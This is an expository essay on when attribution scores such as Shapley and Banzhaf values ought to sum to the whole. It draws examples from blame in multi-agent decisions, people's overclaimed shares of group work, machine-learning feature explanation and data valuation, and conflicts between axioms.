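Efficiency could be unfair if it forces somebody to take blame for a loss they could not have prevented. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) examine this in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* for teams of agents, such as computer programs, that make a series of decisions together. The total loss is the difference between the team's best possible result and its actual result. A coalition's value is the part of that loss its members could have avoided by acting as well as possible while the others behaved as they did.

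In one of their tests, four agents move through a network, and the team succeeds at each step only if at least $m$ of them choose action 1. All four always choose action 0. The table gives the total blame under five methods as a fraction of the loss, calculated from the definitions:

| Agents needed ($m$) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Banzhaf value | 1/2 | 3/2 | 3/2 | 1/2 |
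| Marginal contribution | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Max-efficient rationality | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average participation | 1 | 11/15 | 1/3 | 1/15 |

The "marginal contribution" method assigns each agent blame for the loss it could have avoided on its own. Both this method and the Banzhaf value can assign more total blame than there is loss. The efficiency axiom prevents "too much blame" if the phrase means that total blame exceeds the loss.

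Triantafyllou and colleagues also consider a stricter standard, which they call rationality: no group should receive more blame than the loss it could have avoided by itself. The Shapley value violates this when success requires at least two agents, because it blames each of the four for a quarter of a loss that none could have reduced alone. "Max-efficient rationality" assigns as much blame as the standard allows. The standard protects individuals, but it allows no blame at all when avoiding the loss would have required cooperation.

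Efficiency can also conflict with incentives. Performance monotonicity requires that an agent's blame never rise when the agent switches to behaviour that is at least as good for the team, given what the others do. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method can satisfy performance monotonicity, efficiency, symmetry and a version of the null player axiom together.

A machine with two operators shows why. It produces 1 if both are at their posts and 0 otherwise. If only operator 2 is absent, operator 2 gets all the blame, because operator 2 could have avoided the whole loss and operator 1 could have done nothing more. If both are absent, each gets half, because neither could have avoided the loss alone and their positions are identical. So when operator 1 also leaves, output stays at 0, but operator 1's blame rises from 0 to 1/2. This violates performance monotonicity, since leaving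 did not make the result any worse.

This does not seem to be an objection to efficiency. Operator 1 has stopped doing a necessary job, and most supervisors would want to say so. Performance monotonicity depends only on the difference an act makes when everyone else's behaviour is fixed, the same restriction that leaves the marksmen example without a cause. The condition is more attractive when an agent cannot influence the others and we want to reward it for making the best of their mistakes. In a second test, one agent could override another's moves, and neither the Shapley nor the Banzhaf value gave the overriding agent the least blame when it responded correctly to the other's actual behaviour. Giving up efficiency for the Banzhaf value therefore does not solve the incentive problem.

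The researchers' own method, average participation, divides the loss each coalition could have avoided among the members who matter, then averages over all coalitions. It never assigns too much blame in total and satisfies a weaker form of performance monotonicity. But when success requires all four agents, it assigns blame for only one fifteenth of the loss. Triantafyllou and colleagues recognise that such shortfalls are a drawback. A method that blames nobody satisfies all their basic requirements except efficiency, but accounts for none of the loss.

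A better reason for leaving some blame unassigned is uncertainty about what the agents did. Triantafyllou and colleagues borrow a principle from the jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. In their version, nobody should receive more blame than they would if all the facts were known. One way to ensure this is to calculate each agent's blame under the assumptions most favourable to that agent. The assumptions used for one agent may contradict those used for another, so the resulting amounts can sum to less than the loss, and raising them to the full total would mean blaming someone more because evidence is missing.

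### When people estimate their own share

People who estimate their own contributions to joint work often claim more than 100% in total. *Who's Really Doing the Work?* (Schroeder, 2017) mentions the Beatles' song "Eleanor Rigby", for which John Lennon claimed 70% of the lyrics and Paul McCartney 80%. In a 1979 study, married people's claims about household activities averaged 103% per couple. They also overestimated their share in starting arguments and making a mess, so vanity is not the only explanation.

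*Responsibility is divisible by two, but not by three or four*, a 2011 paper by the psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun, reports similar findings about responsibility. When people rate how responsible each of two partners is, the ratings sum to roughly 100%, but for larger groups they sum to more.

Schroeder, Caruso and Epley, in *Many hands make overlooked work*, tested whether claims about one's own contribution grow in the same way. They expected larger groups to claim more because each member has more of other people's work to overlook. Schroeder's article describes four studies:

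| Participants | Smaller groups | Larger groups |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of academic articles, rating only themselves | 205% (three authors) | 261% (six authors) |
| MBA study groups | less than in larger groups | over 140% (eight or more members) |
| Museum visitors squeezing a handgrip | 104% (three members) | 114% (six members) |
| Online panel recalling past groups | 141% | 171% |

The figures for authors probably overstate the totals, because they rely on claims imputed from first authors, who usually do the most work. An earlier analysis of the same survey found an average of 140%. The handgrip study is the most informative, because the researchers randomly assigned 339 visitors to groups of three or six and a counter recorded every squeeze. When members of the groups of six rated only themselves, their claims totalled 123%.

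Thinking about the others reduced the claims. This could have happened simply because people noticed that percentages must sum to 100. To test this, the researchers asked some of the MBA students only to list the other members' names before rating themselves, without assigning percentages to those members. Their claims fell too, which suggests that overlooking other people's work was part of the problem.

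Schroeder and colleagues write that, logically, members cannot be responsible for more than 100% of a group's output. This is true of the handgrip contest, where a team's score is the sum of its members' squeezes. The Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and counterfactual credit all give each member the number on their own counter, so if the shares members claim total 114%, somebody is mistaken. Other kinds of responsibility can add up to more than 100%. If two songwriters were both indispensable, each can correctly say that the whole song depended on them.

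However, the participants were asked for percentages of the work, which must sum to 100% whatever "responsibility" may mean. Some people may still have answered a different question. In the online study, participants also rated their work on a scale from "none of the work" to "all of the work". Those who had not considered the others based their percentages largely on how much they felt they had done in absolute terms.

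We therefore cannot tell from these experiments whether credit should add up to the whole. Calling the excess a mistake assumes that the shares have a fixed total. If people were instead reporting how much they did or how much depended on them, their answers are not shares and so do not violate efficiency. The findings still matter to anyone who has to divide a bonus or list contributions to an article, because asking each member separately will usually produce a total above 100%, and scaling the answers down would reward whoever exaggerated most.

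## Do scores need to add up when they are used to explain or to rank?

Scores need to add up when they break a prediction into parts or determine payments, but not when they only rank things. Machine learning researchers use the Shapley and Banzhaf values for all of these purposes, with a model's inputs or the items in its training data as the players. Often there is nothing to divide among these players, so the case for efficiency depends on how people use the scores.

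### How features and data become players

To explain a single prediction, one can treat the model's input features as players. The worth of a set of features is the model's prediction when given only those features, minus a baseline, its prediction when given none. Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so the usual remedy is to fill each gap with an average value or a random value from the training data, as Witter, Liu and Musco (2025) describe in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*.

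Suppose a bank's model puts the probability of fraud at 0.1 when it has no information about a payment. It raises this to 0.9 only if the payment comes from a foreign address, through a VPN and at an odd hour. With these three signals as the players, this is a unanimity game with a prize of 0.8. The Shapley value gives each signal about 0.27, and the Banzhaf value gives each 0.2.

To value training data, one treats each item as a player. The worth of a set of items is the performance of a model trained on only those items, for example its accuracy on a separate test set.

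### Explaining a prediction

Efficient scores let a reader reconstruct the prediction. Adding the three Shapley values to the baseline of 0.1 gives 0.9. Adding the Banzhaf values instead gives 0.7, so a customer who asks why the bank blocked the payment gets an explanation that leaves out a quarter of the increase. *Dimensions of Power*, a guide to power indices for explaining AI systems, also justifies efficiency on the grounds that an explanation is expected to account for the total value.

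However, the total depends on the choice of baseline. If the bank used a baseline of 0.5, efficient scores for the same prediction would sum to 0.4.

A more serious objection is that no part of the 0.8 belongs to any single signal, because the model reacts only when all three are present. The Shapley value splits the joint effect equally, but nothing in the model corresponds to a third of it. Counterfactual credit gives each signal 0.8, which is how much the output drops if that signal is missing, and these scores sum to 2.4.

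An explanation can also report joint effects without splitting them among features. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* breaks a model into one effect for every group of features. For a single prediction, these effects are the Harsanyi dividends of the game. In the fraud example, the only effect is 0.8, for the three signals together. Because dividends sum to $v(N)$, an explanation can be complete without scores for single features. But ten features can have 1,023 group effects, too many for most readers.

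Efficient scores are best understood as a summary of these effects that preserves their total but does not distinguish joint effects from separate ones. If each signal raised the probability by 0.27 regardless of the others, the Shapley values would be the same as before. The Banzhaf values would rise from 0.2 to 0.27, so in this case the inefficient value shows the difference.

The guide illustrates the Banzhaf value's failure with a three-feature game. The worth is 0 if the model is given no features, only feature 1, or all three features, and 1 otherwise.

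| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf value | −1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Shapley value | −1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Counterfactual credit | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |

The full prediction equals the baseline, so a breakdown of the difference should sum to 0. The Banzhaf values instead sum to 1/4, as if the features had raised the output by that amount overall. But the Shapley values can mislead too, because feature 2 has a positive score although removing it from the full set would raise the output from 0 to 1. The guide uses the term "counterfactuality" for the requirement that a feature's score have the same sign as the drop in output when that feature is removed from the full set. Of the single-feature indices it compares, only counterfactual credit satisfies this requirement in every game.

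A correct total does not make an explanation informative either. In another game from the guide, the worth is 1 if the model is given only feature 1 or only features 2 and 3, and 0 otherwise. All three Shapley values are 0. They sum to $v(N)$, as efficiency requires, but they do not show that the features affect the worth.

The guide correctly concludes that no single index is best, because different indices answer different questions. But efficiency is still necessary when scores are presented as the parts of a prediction, because presenting them that way implies that they add up.

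### Ranking and the scale factor

Many people use data valuation only to rank items, for example to find mislabelled ones and delete them. Sarpe, Georgakopoulos and Gionis (2026), in *Exact power indices for plurality-voting ensembles*, rank classifiers that vote on a label, so that the weakest can be dropped. Suppose two of three classifiers label an image correctly. A group of classifiers is worth 1 if its majority is right, 1/2 if it ties and 0 otherwise. The Shapley values are 7/12 for each correct classifier and −1/6 for the incorrect one, which add up to 1. The Banzhaf values are 1/2, 1/2 and −1/4, which add up to 3/4. Both the Shapley and Banzhaf values rank the incorrect classifier last.

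In *Beta Shapley*, Kwon and Zou (2021) give up efficiency because multiplying all Shapley values by the same positive number changes their sum but not their order. Wang and Jia (2022) repeat the argument in *Data Banzhaf* and add that a model's accuracy is usually not an amount of money, so the scores don't need to add up to it.

Multiplying every Shapley value by the same positive number changes their total but not their order, so a ranking does not need a correct total. This does not show that a different value would rank the items better. The Banzhaf value is not a rescaled Shapley value, and with four or more players, the two can produce different rankings.

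Dropping efficiency lets us choose the weights. Kwon and Zou prove that two semivalues with the same total in every game are identical, so a semivalue that weights subset sizes differently from the Shapley value must have a different total in at least one game.

Kwon and Zou want to give more weight to small subsets because adding one item to a large subset hardly changes the trained model, which makes the item's effect hard to distinguish from noise. They tested this by flipping the labels of a random 10% of 200 training items. In small subsets, the mislabelled items contributed clearly less than the correct ones. In subsets of more than about 150 items, the two groups were hard to tell apart on all the data sets shown.

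Beta Shapley values are semivalues in which each other item is present with probability $t$, where $t$ follows a beta distribution between 0 and 1. The uniform distribution is a special case and gives the Shapley value. The version called Beta(4, 1) has the density $4(1-t)^3$, so on average a fifth of the other items are present, compared with half under the Shapley value.

### How robust is the Banzhaf ranking?

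Wang and Jia considered a different kind of noise, which comes from training. Neural networks learn by a partly random procedure, so training twice on the same data gives two different accuracies. In one test, they computed the values of 20 images five times, changing only the random seed, and compared the rankings. Rank correlation is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average between runs was 0.001 for counterfactual credit, 0.038 for the Shapley value and 0.856 for the Banzhaf value.

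Wang and Jia's theorem allows any errors in the measured worths of the $2^n$ subsets, even ones an adversary chose. They measure the overall error by the square root of the sum of the squared errors. They consider pairs of items in which one is clearly better, meaning that at every subset size it adds at least $\tau$ more on average than the other. The "safety margin" of a semivalue is the smallest overall error that can change the order of such a pair.

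No semivalue has a larger safety margin than the Banzhaf value. Compared with counterfactual credit, the margin with 20 items is about 13 times as large for the Shapley value and 512 times as large for the Banzhaf value. Errors do the most damage in the subsets with the largest weights, and the Banzhaf value weights all subsets equally, so errors in one subset do no more damage than errors in another. With three items, the Shapley and Banzhaf values have the same margin because they give the same differences between the items' scores.

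This result depends on how one measures the errors. If each worth can be wrong by at most some fixed amount, the comparison between two items changes by at most twice that amount in any subset. Every semivalue then preserves the order as long as the amount is below $\tau/2$, so the Banzhaf value has no advantage. It does have an advantage if the errors in different subsets are independent and equally large, because equal weights average them out best.

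The theorem also requires the better item to be ahead by $\tau$ at every subset size, but Kwon and Zou found that the difference nearly disappears in large subsets. If small subsets carry most of the information, a value that gives them more weight may rank the items better. Wang and Jia acknowledge that a worst-case guarantee may be too demanding when the source of the noise is known.

Their practical tests gave mixed results. They flipped 10% of the labels in 13 data sets and checked whether the mislabelled items received the lowest values. The Banzhaf value did best on six data sets, the Shapley value and Beta(4, 1) on three each, and counterfactual credit on one. The Banzhaf value did better when they used the scores to decide how often to use each item in training. Its scores led to the most accurate model, or tied for the most accurate, on 11 of the 13 data sets.

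Efficiency also affects how easy the scores are to compute. Exact calculation would require training a model on every subset, so researchers sample subsets at random. An item's Banzhaf value is the average worth of the subsets that contain it minus the average worth of those that don't, so every trained model helps estimate every item's value. Witter and colleagues extend this approach to other values by weighting each sampled subset according to its size. They also note that efficiency helps regression methods estimate the Shapley value, because the total is already known. For most other values, these methods must also estimate the total, which adds error.

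### What later work found

Changing the performance measure can also change a ranking. In *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025) ranked training items by their effect on accuracy and again by their effect on the F1 score, another common measure of a classifier's performance. The table shows the rank correlation between the two rankings for three of their eight data sets.

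| Data set | Shapley value | Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|
| Titanic | −0.19 | 0.94 |
| Credit | −0.47 | 0.87 |
| Pol | 0.67 | 0.40 |

The Banzhaf ranking was more stable than the Shapley ranking on every data set except Pol. On the Titanic and Credit data, the Shapley ranking partly reversed when the measure changed, which makes it a poor basis for deleting items unless there is a reason to prefer one measure. A stable ranking can still be wrong, and these correlations do not show which items were useful.

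Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, consider an analyst who fits a regression with 100 variables to 1,000 records. The method does not work with fewer than 100 records, so the analyst has to decide what smaller subsets are worth. The analyst can treat them as worthless or use a modified method that can handle them. Both choices are defensible, and neither changes the model trained on all 1,000 records.

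The Shapley value gives these small subsets a tenth of the total weight, so the decision can change the scores considerably. The Banzhaf value gives them almost none, because a random subset nearly always contains between 450 and 550 records. Efficiency can't be used to choose between the options, because the Shapley values have the same sum under both. Diehl and Wilson warn that a dishonest analyst could search for the option that favours particular contributors.

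### When the scores become payments

Diehl and Wilson separate uses that depend on the size of the scores, such as paying contributors, from uses that depend only on rank. *Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) applies this distinction to federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together without pooling their data. These organisations commonly have a fixed budget to share, so efficiency is a natural and often necessary requirement. Someone who owns all the data and only wants to know which items help the model has no budget to divide.

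A ranking does not determine payments. Suppose four hospitals share a budget of 1,200 for a model that works only with the records of both large hospitals and at least one of the small ones. This is the four-player committee in which two players hold a veto. Under the Shapley value, each large hospital receives 500 and each small one 100. Under the Banzhaf value, they receive 450 and 150. Both methods use up the whole budget and rank the hospitals in the same order, but each small hospital receives 50 more under the Banzhaf value.

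Requiring scores to add up to a fixed total can cause problems when someone adds useless data. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) reports a test with a classifier that labels each new item by looking at the most similar training items. After the researchers added meaningless training items, the original items' total Shapley value fell by more than 25%. The original items' Banzhaf values did not change, and the meaningless items' Banzhaf values were zero. If the additions leave the full model's performance unchanged, efficiency means that any value assigned to them reduces the original items' total by the same amount, which a seller could exploit by padding a data set.

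One can protect original data against copies without giving up efficiency. If a data set is worth 1 and someone adds an exact copy, both the Shapley and the Banzhaf value give the original and the copy 1/2 each. *Rethinking Data Value* (2025) instead values data in the order the production process uses them, and gives each stage the improvement it adds. The original then receives 1 and the copy 0, and the payments still sum to 1. The method gives up equal treatment between stages, which is reasonable here because the copy could not exist without the original. It does not help against useless data that a seller offers as original, since the Shapley value still divides the improvement among data in the same stage.

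### Dividing the conflict between axioms

The same question arises outside machine learning. In *The probability of satisfying axioms*, Bardier (2025) studies economic rules, such as voting methods, that cannot always satisfy every desirable axiom. The axioms are the players in a cooperative game. The worth of a set of axioms is the probability that the rule violates at least one of them, so $v(N)$ is the overall degree of incompatibility.

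Bardier requires the axioms' shares to sum to this overall degree. This is the efficiency axiom, which Bardier calls "allocation of incompatibility". The Shapley value is the only value that satisfies it together with anonymity and a version of Young's marginality. Young's proof does not apply directly, because it uses unanimity games, which cannot arise from probabilities of this kind.

In this setting the Shapley value has a simple meaning. Whenever the rule fails, it divides the failure equally among the axioms that the rule violates. Suppose a voting method satisfies axioms A, B and C in 70% of elections, violates only A in 18%, and violates all three in 12%:

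| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 22% | 4% | 4% | 30% |
| Banzhaf value | 21% | 3% | 3% | 27% |
| Counterfactual credit | 18% | 0% | 0% | 18% |

The Banzhaf value, which Bardier also defines for this problem, leaves 3 of the 30 percentage points unassigned because it counts only three quarters of the failures that involve all three axioms. This is a defect if the scores are meant to break down the 30%. For a designer choosing a single axiom to give up, the last row is more useful. It shows that giving up A would remove 18 percentage points of the failures, while giving up only B or only C would remove none.
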